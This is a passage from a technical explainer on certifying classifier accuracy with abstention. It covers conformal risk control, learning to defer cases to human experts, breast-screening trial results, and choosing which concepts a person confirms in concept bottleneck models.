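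An auditor may instead need to refute a vendor's claim that *some* permitted threshold meets the target. The auditor must then show that every permitted threshold fails, because the vendor can point to any that passes. Cieślak and Czyżewski analyse a test that rejects the claim only if all of them fail. It needs no correction for the number of thresholds, because if the claim is true, at least one threshold meets the target, and the test can wrongly reject the claim only by failing that one. The test still needs more labelled cases when the vendor has more freedom. If the vendor may accept any combination of up to K score ranges, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to K, though less steeply when the vendor promises high coverage.

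### Two kinds of promise

The certificates described so far hold *with high probability over the certification sample*. If 100 clinics each drew their own certification set and followed the procedure at 95% confidence, we would expect at most about five to get a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit.

Other methods guarantee only that the error rate is within the limit on average over the certification sample and the next case. If all clinics had equal coverage, half could have a true error rate of 3% and half 7%, and the average would still be 5%. This might be enough for a company that certifies many similar systems and cares about total errors. A single clinic has one certification set and cannot tell which half it is in, so the high-probability guarantee is more useful to it.

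A guarantee that holds on average allows more coverage than one that holds with high probability, because it needs less margin for an unlucky sample. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, compared both kinds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 1,000 certification cases and a 90% accuracy target. Over 100 random draws, the methods with an average guarantee had accuracy close to 90%. The high-probability method was well above the target, and its results varied more from draw to draw.

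### When a stricter threshold raises the error rate

Many methods for controlling errors assume that a stricter setting never increases the error. This is true of the total number of wrong answers, since a stricter threshold cannot add any. But selective accuracy is a ratio, so it falls if the removed answers were more accurate than the remaining ones, as in the earlier example of the new camera.

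Searching for the best threshold can undermine the accuracy guarantee if the true error rate does not rise steadily with coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof treats each threshold in the binary search as if the operator had chosen it in advance, but the labels determine which threshold the search tries next. Their correction is enough if the error rate does rise steadily. Otherwise, a cautious operator should correct for every threshold that the search could have reached. *COIN* (2025), a method for language models that answer questions, keeps the most permissive threshold whose error bound meets the target, and assumes that error rates are nearly monotonic in practice. That may be reasonable for a score that ranks cases well, but the operator has to check this extra assumption.

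The six-step procedure doesn't need the assumption, because its corrected bounds hold for all candidates at once, whatever the order of their error rates. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) extends this idea to three quantities: the error rate, the coverage, and a measure of usefulness that weighs the value of answers against the cost of abstentions. It handles the error rate, which is a ratio, by giving each case a score. For a 5% limit, a wrong answer scores 0.95, a right answer −0.05 and an abstention 0. The error rate is within the limit exactly when the average score is zero or less. For the clinic at τ = 0.10, the total is 26 × 0.95 − 524 × 0.05, or −1.5, so the observed error rate is only just within the limit. The method adds a margin for chance variation to the average score and checks that the result is still zero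 or less.

Among the thresholds that meet both the error limit and a minimum coverage, the method picks the one with the highest guaranteed usefulness. If no threshold meets both, it returns "infeasible". The minimum coverage rules out a system that meets its accuracy target by answering almost nothing. With five candidate thresholds, 95% confidence and a minimum coverage of 25%, the method needs at least 1,034 certification cases, slightly more than the clinic has. In Yu and Liu's tests, it certified 22 percentage points more coverage than a Hoeffding method on one image-labelling task, but the Hoeffding method did better on another.

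For the average promise, Angelopoulos uses an equivalent score and replaces the monotonicity assumption with *stability*, which is how little the result changes when one case enters or leaves the certification set. If the chosen threshold barely moves, the average score on new cases can exceed its limit only slightly. In the ImageNet test, the estimated excess was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% with one.

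The excess of 0.006 is an average over all cases, including abstentions. The excess among answered cases is this figure divided by coverage, so at 50% coverage accuracy could fall 1.2 percentage points short of the target. The paper's formula for selective accuracy omits this division. Angelopoulos estimates the excess by resampling the certification set but does not prove that the estimate is reliable, leaving that to future work.

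Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that with a fixed list of m candidate settings and n certification cases, the average loss can exceed its limit by an amount of order √(log m / n). Going from 10 to 100 candidates raises this amount by about 40%, while halving it takes four times as many cases. An operator can therefore use a fairly long list of candidates if the certification set is large.

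### Single cases, subgroups and new populations

A certificate limits the average error rate over all the cases the model answers. It does not limit the error rate in a subgroup or the risk for a single patient, whose case may be close to the threshold and much riskier than the average. Suppose 10% of the answered images come from one hospital, where 30% of the answers are wrong, and 2% are wrong elsewhere. The overall error rate is 4.8%, which is within a 5% limit.

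A certificate can fail when the population changes. In the same example, if that hospital's share of answered images grows to 20%, the overall error rate rises to 7.6%, even though the model is no worse at any hospital. The proofs assume that certification cases and future cases come from the same population, or at least that they are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

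Zhou and Wang tested what happens when this assumption fails. They simulated six groups with different error rates, set the threshold on three groups and tested it on the other three. The certified rules were allowed to exceed their limit in 10% of trials. With Clopper-Pearson, they did so in 27% of trials at a 10% limit and in 30% at a 20% limit. At a 5% limit the rate was 11%, too close to the permitted 10% to count as a clear failure. When all six groups appeared in both samples, the same rule exceeded its limit in at most 1% of trials, so the bound did not cause the failures.

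Real data showed a similar pattern. For the detector of AI-generated images, Zhou and Wang left three of seven image generators out of the certification set and tested on them. At a 20% limit, Clopper-Pearson never failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. For the machine recordings, almost all failures came from a single machine type, valves.

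To fix this, they computed a separate threshold for each group in the certification set and used the strictest. In the simulation with a 10% limit, this reduced failures with Clopper-Pearson from 27% to 1% of trials, but coverage fell from 62% to 2% because each group had few cases and the hardest group determined the threshold for all. The threshold still carries no guarantee for a group that is missing from the certification set.

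## Handing whole cases to a person

A certificate covers only the model's answers, so the system as a whole can still miss the target.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the operator requires 97% accuracy. The model answers the 700 cases at confidence 0.99 and 0.95 and gets 685 right, or 97.9%. People decide the other 300. If they get 92% of these right, they add 276 right decisions, so system accuracy is 961 out of 1,000, or 96.1%. In general,

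system accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × human accuracy on the deferred cases.

The model would have got 220 of the 300 deferred cases right (about 73%), so deferring them raises system accuracy as long as people get more than 220 right. For the system to reach the 97% target, people would have to get 285 right (95%).

An operator who knows nothing about the reviewers can guarantee accuracy only on the cases the model decides. If the model decides 70% of cases and is certified to be 97% accurate on them, the operator can guarantee about 679 correct decisions per 1,000 cases, plus however many the reviewers get right among the 300 sent to them.

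The operator can instead certify the whole system, including the reviewers, by applying the binomial bound to the final decisions. This requires a certification set in which people have decided the deferred cases. To certify 97% accuracy at 95% confidence, with 1,000 cases in the set and a threshold fixed in advance, the system can make at most about 20 errors. The model is expected to make 15, which leaves five for the reviewers, so they would need to get 98.3% of their 300 cases right. The certificate holds only while the reviewers work as they did in the test.

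### When to defer

Learning to defer, the approach that Madras and colleagues introduced, trains a model for system accuracy instead of selective accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the goal as a loss that counts every wrong final decision:

L = Pr(the model answers and is wrong) + Pr(the model defers and the person is wrong).

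This is one minus system accuracy. Suppose that on a given case the model's best label is right with probability p and the person is right with probability q. Answering adds an expected error of 1 − p, and deferring adds 1 − q. Choosing the smaller of the two on every case minimises the total, so the system should defer when

q ≥ p.

Chow's rule compares p with a fixed number. Here the number is q, which can differ from case to case.

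Suppose people are right on 75% of the 200 cases at confidence 0.80 and on 95% of the 100 cases at 0.60. Perhaps the cases at 0.80 are confusing for everyone, while those at 0.60 are easy for anyone who knows the patient's history. The operator has these options:

| Cases people decide | Coverage | Selective accuracy | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| The 100 at 0.60 | 90% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
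| The 100 at 0.60 and the 200 at 0.80 | 70% | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Deferring all 300 cases to people gives 685 + 150 + 95 = 930 right decisions. If the model keeps the 200 cases at 0.80, it gets 160 of them right, compared with the reviewers' 150. The total rises to 940, and people review only 100 cases.

The best division of these 300 cases leaves both selective accuracy and system accuracy below the 97% target. Selective accuracy falls to 93.9% because the model now answers harder cases, so an operator who must certify 97% accuracy on the model's answers cannot use this division. Limiting the model to 700 answers results in ten fewer correct decisions per 1,000 cases. System accuracy stays below 97% because the rule only picks the better decision-maker for each case. Raising it further requires a better model, better reviewers or a way to combine their knowledge.

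Madras and colleagues describe a simple way to add deferral to a trained yes/no classifier. The operator tunes two cut-offs on the classifier's probability to minimise the loss of the whole system, and the model defers when the probability falls between them. However, this rule treats all images with the same probability alike. If reviewers are good at some of those images and bad at others, the deferral decision must also depend on the image itself, so Madras and colleagues train a network that uses both the probability and the image.

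### Training with a surrogate loss

The loss L is hard to minimise directly. Training adjusts a network in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. But L counts errors, and a small step usually changes no decision, so L stays the same whichever direction the step takes. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute called a *surrogate loss*. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising L, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

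Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more label. The network gives each label, including "defer", a positive score s, and the scores add up to 1. The loss on a training case is

−log s(true label) − log s(defer), if the person was right on that case, and

−log s(true label), if the person was wrong.

Training therefore raises the score for "defer" on the kinds of cases where the person tends to be right. When the training loss is at its minimum, each ordinary label's score is its probability divided by 1 + q, and the score for "defer" is q divided by 1 + q, where q is the probability that the person is right. Choosing the highest score gives the decision the rule requires. For a yes/no case where the model's confidence is 0.80 and people are right 75% of the time, the two labels score 0.457 and 0.114 and "defer" scores 0.429, so the model answers. If its confidence is 0.60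 and people are right 95% of the time, the labels score 0.308 and 0.205 and "defer" scores 0.487, so the model defers.

An inconsistent surrogate loss can fail badly. Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss of Madras and colleagues to more than two labels and proved that the extended loss is not consistent. When they used it to train a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the model learned never to defer. The model's loss on the training images went towards zero while the simulated person's loss stayed the same, so training always favoured answering.

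Consistency is also limited because it assumes a model flexible enough to represent the best rule, and a simple model may not be. A second property, *realizable consistency*, applies when some combination of the permitted models makes no errors together with the person. Minimising the surrogate must then find such a combination. The loss that failed on the photographs has this property. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) seeks losses with both properties.

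### Training the classifier together with the deferral rule

An operator could also train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and defer when the second model's probability is higher than the classifier's confidence in its own answer. This also leads to the best rule with unlimited data and flexible models. A simple classifier, however, can waste capacity on cases it will never have to decide. If the person is perfect on one group of patients, for example, the classifier is still trained to fit that group and may do worse on the others as a result.

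Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 200 simulated datasets with two groups and a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary. On average, joint training made the system 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the separate method did (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). The gain appeared only when they set the loss to ignore the labels of cases the person got right. With other settings, joint training matched the separate method.

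Joint training also helped when data were scarce. In another test on CIFAR-10, the simulated person classified five of the categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached a system accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for the separate method.

A specialised classifier that has not learned the cases people usually handle will do poorly on them if the reviewers are unavailable. Specialising a classifier also means retraining it, so the operator has to certify its accuracy again. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, distinguish this single-stage training from two-stage training, which fixes the classifier first and then learns only whom to send each case to. Two-stage training suits an operator who already has a working model.

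### Records of human decisions

To estimate q, the operator needs cases with both a true label and a person's decision, but ordinary training data usually have only the true label. Mozannar and Sontag tried to use fewer human decisions. They had 50,000 photographs without human decisions and 5,000 with decisions from a simulated average person, drawn from the labels that about fifty annotators had given each image. They trained a model on the 5,000 photographs to predict when this person errs, and used its predictions to fill in the missing records for the other 50,000.

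| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with filled-in records | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Joint training, then adjustment on the 5,000 images | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Separate models for classifier and person | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The person alone was right on 95.2% of images. The separate method reduced the human work by almost 80% but did not improve on that accuracy. Joint training with filled-in records was about one percentage point more accurate than the person alone, but people still had to label almost half of the images.

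An operator should not use a reviewer's overall accuracy in the formula for system accuracy, because images that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. The same figures imply that the person was right on about 93% of the images deferred by the best method and 91% of those deferred by the separate method, both below the person's average of 95.2%.

Madras and colleagues argue that the records need not come from the person who will review the cases. They suggest pooling many people's decisions, because research has found common patterns in human errors. Pooled records are easier to collect, but they cannot show that one dermatologist is better than another at a certain kind of lesion.

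Once the system is running, people decide only the cases it defers, so the records contain human decisions for those cases alone. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies how a system can keep learning from this limited feedback when it also arrives late.

### Costs and limits on workload

The rule q ≥ p ignores the cost of human time. To include it, the operator can add a fixed amount to the loss for each deferral. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* defines the cost of deferring as α + β when the expert is wrong and β when the expert is right. With α set to 1, the system should defer only when q − p exceeds β.

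At the clinic's earlier prices of $30 per review and $300 per error, β is 0.1, so deferring a case saves money only if the person is over ten percentage points more likely than the model to be right. Deferring the 100 cases at confidence 0.60 costs $3,000 and prevents 35 errors that would have cost $10,500. If reviewers were right on 85% of the 200 cases at 0.80, deferring those cases would cost $6,000 and prevent ten errors, saving only $3,000, so they should be left to the model.

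When review time is limited, the operator should defer cases in descending order of q − p until that time runs out. This has the same effect as raising the fee until the reviewers can handle every deferred case. The cases with the largest q − p are not always those on which the model is least confident. Suppose reviewers can take 100 cases, and are right on 65% of cases where the model's confidence is 0.60 and 95% of those where it is 0.80. Reviewing 100 cases at 0.80 adds 15 right decisions, while reviewing 100 at 0.60 adds only five.

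A fixed penalty for deferring also doesn't account for queues. When every reviewer is busy, another deferral delays the cases already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* therefore makes the penalty depend on the current state of the system. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses long-run limits, such as each person's working hours, with a method that learns during use who is good at which cases. The paper notes that most earlier methods learn their rule once from stored data and assume one model and one human. Reviewers can also tire, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes their expected accuracy depend on how many cases they have already handled.

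### Several experts

With several experts available, the system sends each case to the expert or classifier with the lowest expected cost, counting both errors and fees. A hospital could choose among its model, a general radiologist and a more expensive specialist.

Training such a system can be expensive, because the standard method collects every expert's answer on every training case. DeSalvo and colleagues reduce this cost by asking at most one expert per case:

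1. Start with a large set of candidate rules for assigning cases.
2. For each training case, pick one expert at random.
3. Ask that expert with a probability that depends on how much the remaining rules disagree about the expert's suitability for the case.
4. Give answers that were unlikely to be collected more weight, so that the selection does not bias the results.
5. Drop rules that are clearly worse than the best one so far.

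In their experiments, this matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries, and the savings grew with the number of experts. The budget in the paper's title applies only to training, so an operator who is short of reviewers in daily use still needs a separate limit on deferrals.

Some experts do better with extra information, such as a second photograph or a patient's test results. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both the expert and the information to buy for that expert. Suppose a generalist errs on 10% of a certain kind of case and a specialist on 12%. A system that compared them without extra information would choose the generalist. But suppose a second photograph reduces the generalist's errors to 9% and the specialist's to 4%. If an error costs 1 and the photograph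 costs 0.02, the specialist with the photograph has an expected cost of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the generalist, who does best without it.

A natural surrogate loss multiplies one term for choosing the expert by another for choosing the information. Montreuil and colleagues show that this surrogate can be inconsistent, because an option nobody would use can change the choice of expert. In their example, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 alone and 0.90 with extra information, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The first expert alone is the best choice, but training with the product surrogate selects the second.

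### A person's answer as advice

In ordinary deferral, the expert's answer becomes the final decision. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) let the system correct the answer before using it. The expert can be a person or another model. Their example is a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature but consistently forecasts too high. Its forecast may not be worth paying for if the system has to use it unchanged, but it becomes useful once the system learns to subtract the usual error.

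For each case, the system either uses its own prediction or pays one expert for an answer, which it then corrects. It chooses the correction function before seeing the answer, but the size of the correction can depend on how far the expert and the model disagree. Early on, a useful expert can appear too expensive because the system has not yet learned the right correction, and the method allows for this when it decides whom to ask. In four tests, the method had lower total costs, including fees, than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

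These tests involved predicting numbers, not labels, and the system was given the true outcome after every prediction. In many medical settings, the outcome is known only years later, or only for patients who have further tests. Still, the method shows that an expert can help without making the final decision.

### Results from breast screening

Breast screening has produced some of the best evidence on dividing cases between a model and people. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, but staff are scarce. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) puts the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028.

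Verboom and colleagues tested deferral based on the model's uncertainty, using 41,469 Dutch mammograms taken between 2003 and 2018. According to Healthcare in Europe, the AI cleared a woman or recalled her for further tests only when it was confident, and two radiologists read all other exams. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists would have read 61.9% of exams, so coverage was 38.1%. The probability that the AI scored a random exam with cancer above a random exam without was 0.96 among the exams it was certain about and 0.87 among the others. With the best-performing uncertainty score, the AI would have missed one cancer that radiologists had found at screening.

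The researchers also estimated how many women the combined system would have recalled and how many cancers it would have found. These estimates come close to measuring the accuracy of the whole system, but they rely on readings that radiologists made when they saw every exam, and radiologists might read differently if they received only the doubtful ones. A member of the team told RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, that screening is not yet at the point where women can go home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram.

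An earlier retrospective study by Leibig and colleagues compared the combined system with each of its parts. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives the share of cancers found (sensitivity) and the share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity):

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI clears normal exams, radiologists read the rest with AI support | 89.8% | 94.4% |

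The AI was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the combination was better than either alone. This is possible if the AI is reliable on the exams it classifies itself. But radiologists also had help from the AI on the exams they read, so deferral does not account for the whole gain.

The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results came out in 2026, was the largest of these tests to assign women at random. It assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026). In the AI-supported group, the AI marked suspicious areas and sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, so at least one person read every mammogram.

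The trial measured the outcomes of the whole system. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. False positives did not rise significantly.

The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one, because a higher detection rate does not show how many cancers the system missed. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cases against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result supports the claim that AI-supported screening missed no more cancers than standard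 reading, within the margin the trial allowed, but it is weaker evidence that AI-supported screening missed fewer.

The British study shows how people can change a system's accuracy after the model has answered. The AI replaced the second reader for mammograms from 50,000 women, and 22 human readers then settled the 8,732 cases that went to arbitration. Sensitivity and specificity of the whole process were not meaningfully worse than with two human readers. The arbitrators overturned many of the AI's wrong recalls but also some correct ones, so the whole process missed some cancers the AI had found.

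## Asking a person to confirm features before abstaining

When a model abstains on a mammogram, a radiologist reads the whole image, even if only one detail was uncertain. Joren and colleagues introduced a conceptual safeguard that requires less human work. If a concept bottleneck model's label probability lies between τ and 1 − τ (the *abstention band*), a person confirms whether one or more concepts are present. Each answer replaces the detector's probability for that concept with 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent", and the front-end model recomputes the label probability. The system abstains only if the new value is still in the band.

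People confirm concepts only when the model would otherwise abstain, so confirmation cannot lower coverage. How much it raises coverage depends on which concepts people confirm and how strongly those concepts determine the label.

### Training the two parts separately

The concept detector learns from images with concept labels. The front-end model learns from true concept labels paired with final labels, so its training doesn't use the detector's output. Joren and colleagues call this independent training, and it needs only standard tools. They used an existing image network for the detectors and logistic regression for the front-end model. If some images lack labels for some concepts, an operator can train a separate detector for each concept on the images that have labels for it.

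Both parts must also be calibrated. Joren and colleagues suggest Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's scores into probabilities.

Training the front-end model on the detector's output would make confirmation less reliable. Suppose the detector usually gives streaks a probability of 0.3 when they are present and 0.1 when they are absent. A front-end model trained on these probabilities learns to treat 0.3 as strong evidence of streaks. When a dermatologist confirms the streaks, the value changes to 1, which was not in the training data, so the front-end model's output may be wrong.

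In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared the training methods and found that correcting concepts generally helped most after independent training. On one set of skin images, correcting concepts increased the error of models trained in other ways.

### Averaging over the possible concepts

The front-end model expects each concept to be either present or absent, but the detector supplies probabilities. Joren and colleagues therefore run the front-end model on every possible combination of concepts and average the results, weighting each combination by its probability. Let q_k be the detector's probability for concept k, and let f(c) be the front-end model's output for a combination c, in which c_k is 1 if concept k is present and 0 if it is absent. The label probability for an image x is then

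Pr(y = 1 | x) = Σ_c f(c) × Π_k q_k^(c_k) × (1 − q_k)^(1 − c_k).

The product multiplies one factor per concept: q_k if the combination includes the concept, and 1 − q_k if it does not. The formula relies on two assumptions:

- **The label depends on the image only through the concepts.** Once the concepts are known, the image adds nothing, so f(c) is the right label probability for every image with those concepts.
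- **The concepts are independent given the image.** The probability of a combination is then the product of the separate probabilities.

If both assumptions hold and the two parts give true probabilities, the formula gives the true label probability. Either assumption can fail, for example when a lesion's size matters but is not among the concepts, or when two concepts describe wing colours that exclude each other.

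Suppose a model has two concepts, and the detector gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6.

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Probability of the combination | Front-end output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Present | Absent | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Absent | Present | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Absent | Absent | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.03 |

The weighted average is 0.651. With τ = 0.1 the abstention band runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so the model abstains.

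Two simpler methods give results that are too high. Rounding both detector probabilities up to "present" gives 0.97, so the model would answer with unjustified confidence. Putting 0.7 and 0.6 directly into the front-end model, using the logistic regression that exactly fits the four outputs in the table, gives 0.747, which is about ten percentage points too high.

The number of combinations doubles with each added concept. The 17 concepts for skin lesions give 131,072 combinations, which a computer can handle easily, but the 112 concepts in a widely used set of bird images give about 5 × 10³³. For large sets, Joren and colleagues suggest sampling combinations according to their probabilities and averaging over the sample. The sample must be large enough to show which side of the threshold a case is on. In the two-concept example, an average over five draws would typically be off by 0.14,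 and one over 1,000 draws by 0.01.

### The gain from confirming a concept

Joren and colleagues choose concepts by their *gain*:

gain = q(1 − q) × (label probability if present − label probability if absent)².

The factor q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the detector is. It is largest at q = 0.5 and zero when the detector is certain. The squared difference measures how much the label probability changes when the system sets the concept to 1 and then to 0, leaving the other concepts at their current probabilities.

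| | Detector | Label probability if present | If absent | Difference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.7 | 0.822 | 0.252 | 0.570 | 0.068 |
| Concept 2 | 0.6 | 0.799 | 0.429 | 0.370 | 0.033 |

A person confirms concept 1 first because it affects the label more and has about twice the gain, even though the detector is less certain about concept 2.

Confirming only one of the two concepts is not enough, because all four possible label probabilities are between 0.1 and 0.9, where the model abstains. If a person confirms both, the model can answer when both concepts are present (0.97) or both are absent (0.03), which happens with probability 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. In the other 46% of cases, the label probability is 0.60 or 0.40, and the model still abstains even though every concept is now known. A person then has to decide the whole case using information that the concepts leave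 out.

Concept 1 has the highest gain even though confirming it cannot resolve the case, because the gain measures how widely the possible label probabilities are spread. It is the variance of the label probability after confirmation, around an average that stays at 0.651 (0.7 × 0.822 + 0.3 × 0.252). The formula does not include τ. If the operator raised τ to 0.2, confirming concept 1 would resolve the case 70% of the time, because 0.822 is above the new limit of 0.8, but its gain would still be 0.068.

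Ranking by gain can therefore waste confirmations. Suppose the batch also contains two cases with a label probability of 0.87. Each has one concept with a detector probability of 0.5, and confirming it moves the label probability to 0.93 or 0.81. The gain is only 0.0036, but the chance of an answer is 50%. If people have time for two confirmations, ranking by gain assigns both to the two-concept case, which yields 0.54 answers on average. Using one on each of the other two cases would yield 1.0 on average.

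Ranking single concepts by their chance of resolving a case has the opposite weakness. Both concepts in the first case would score zero, so nobody would confirm either, even though confirming both resolves the case more than half the time. Finding such pairs requires scoring combinations of concepts. Seventeen concepts give 136 pairs and 680 groups of three per case, which is manageable, but the number grows quickly for larger groups.

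### Spending a budget across many cases

People can rarely confirm every useful concept. The algorithm of Joren and colleagues takes a batch of cases on which the model abstained, a cost for confirming each concept and a total confirmation budget:

1. Compute the gain of every concept in every case.
2. Select the case and concept with the highest gain among those not yet selected.
3. Subtract the cost of that confirmation from the budget.
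4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out or nothing is left to select.

People then complete the selected confirmations, and the model recomputes the label probabilities. The gains come from the detector's original probabilities and do not change during selection, so the algorithm is equivalent to sorting all the confirmations once and going down the list. As printed, it stops only when the budget is below zero, so an operator with a strict limit should check that the next confirmation fits within the remaining budget before adding it.

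The costs determine how soon the budget runs out but do not affect the order of confirmations. Suppose the budget is 10 and the concept with the highest gain, 0.068, costs 10 because only a specialist can confirm it. Ten other confirmations have a gain of 0.060 each and cost 1 each. The algorithm spends the whole budget on the specialist's confirmation. Dividing each gain by its cost would put the other ten first, for a total gain of 0.60.

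Sharing a budget of confirmations across cases lets people concentrate on those where confirmation helps most. Shin and colleagues compared this with giving every image the same number of confirmations. On the bird images, sharing reduced errors more under all but one of their rules for choosing concepts. But sharing requires a batch of cases, such as a day's scans at a hospital. When cases arrive one by one and need an immediate decision, a fixed number of confirmations per case is easier to apply.

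### Asking one question at a time

An operator who plans confirmations in advance does not need a reviewer on call, but the plan cannot be adjusted based on the answers. Suppose the plan lists two concepts for each of 100 cases, and in half of them the first answer is enough for the model to answer. Reviewers who follow the plan make 200 confirmations. Asking one question at a time and stopping when the model can answer would take 150, leaving 50 for other cases.

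An answer can also make another question pointless. If the label is "yes" only when two concepts are both present, and a person finds that one is absent, confirming the other cannot change the result. A plan based on the original probabilities would still include that question.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, use a one-at-a-time version. For each unconfirmed concept they compute

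score = q(1 − q) × |label probability if present − label probability if absent| / cost.

A person confirms the concept with the highest score, and the system recalculates the label probability and the remaining scores. The system stops when the label probability leaves the abstention band, when no remaining concept would change that probability, or when the person reaches the confirmation limit.

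The score divides by cost and uses the absolute difference, where the gain uses its square. Before the division, the score equals half the average size of the change in the label probability, so it gives less weight than the gain does to large but unlikely changes. Suppose concept A has a detector probability of 0.5 and a difference of 0.3, while concept B has 0.9 and 0.6. Concept B has the higher gain, 0.032 against 0.023, because there is a 10% chance that it is absent, which would make the label probability fall sharply. At equal cost, concept A has the higher score, 0.075 against 0.054.

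Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, earlier proposed a method that also asks for one concept at a time within a budget. It scores each concept by adding the detector's uncertainty to the concept's influence on the label and subtracting the cost, with weights tuned on separate data. The method did better than asking in a fixed or random order on images of birds, chests and knees. In another test on the bird images, uncertainty or influence alone also beat the fixed order, and combining them worked best.

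Their influence formula must be changed before it can be used in a conceptual safeguard. It averages the label probability over the possible answers, then compares that average with the current probability. Under the safeguard's averaging formula the two are always equal, as with the 0.651 above, so every concept would have zero influence. Averaging the size of the change each answer would cause, as Skirzyński and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

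### Other rules for choosing a concept

The simplest rule for choosing which concept to confirm is random choice, which is the usual baseline. Another rule is to confirm the concept whose detector probability is closest to 0.5, which requires no calculation with the front-end model. Other rules estimate how confirmation would affect the label. Shin and colleagues tested one that uses the expected drop in the label's *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 0.5. Skirzyński and colleagues use *responsiveness*, the chance that confirmation changes the predicted label, for models that always answer.

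The rules disagree on the two-concept example:

| Rule | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Confirmed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | Either |
| Detector probability closest to 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Concept 2 |
| Chance that the label changes | 0.30 | 0.40 | Concept 2 |
| Gain | 0.068 | 0.033 | Concept 1 |
| Expected drop in entropy (bits) | 0.216 | 0.105 | Concept 1 |
| Chance of leaving the abstention band | 0 | 0 | Neither |

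A single confirmation is most likely to change the label by showing that concept 2 is absent, which lowers the label probability from 0.651 to 0.429. A model that always answers would switch from "yes" to "no". A conceptual safeguard would abstain both before and after, so whether a confirmation can change the label is a poor guide to whether it will increase coverage.

Choosing which concepts to confirm first can save people a lot of work. When Shin and colleagues tested a model that identifies bird species, halving its error took 43 confirmations per image with concepts chosen at random, but only 12 when people confirmed the most uncertain concepts first. On skin images, a rule based on the expected change in the prediction did best, but its advantage over random choice was smaller. The models in these tests never abstained, so the figures measure accuracy over all images and do not show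 how many abstentions each rule would resolve.

No rule was best in every case. On artificial data, the entropy rule did worse than random choice when every class had distinctive concepts, but when groups of ten classes had similar concepts, it did better than every other rule an operator could use in practice. An operator should therefore compare rules on past cases with known concepts by counting how many abstentions each rule resolves for the same number of confirmations.

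Computing time rarely affects the choice of rule because, as Shin and colleagues point out, an expert's time normally costs far more. Rules that predict the effect on the label run the front-end model about twice per concept, or a little over 200 times for 112 concepts.

### When confirming costs less than deciding the case

Confirming a concept can take less time than deciding the whole case because the person answers a narrower question. Skirzyński and colleagues illustrate this with completed Sudoku grids. A grid is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9, so a full check covers 27 concepts. If the model is unsure, a person might need to check only one row and one block.

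Confirming a feature can also require less expertise than identifying the class. Joren and colleagues note that many people can tell whether a bird has red wings, but fewer can identify a red-faced cormorant. The concepts for chest X-rays vary more in difficulty. According to Chauhan and colleagues, a non-expert can recognise a fracture or a medical device, but recognising an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some findings require a radiologist. After consulting experts, they set the costs of easy, moderate and difficult concepts at 1, 3 and 10. A hospital could use such a scale to send each question to the least expensive person qualified to answer it.

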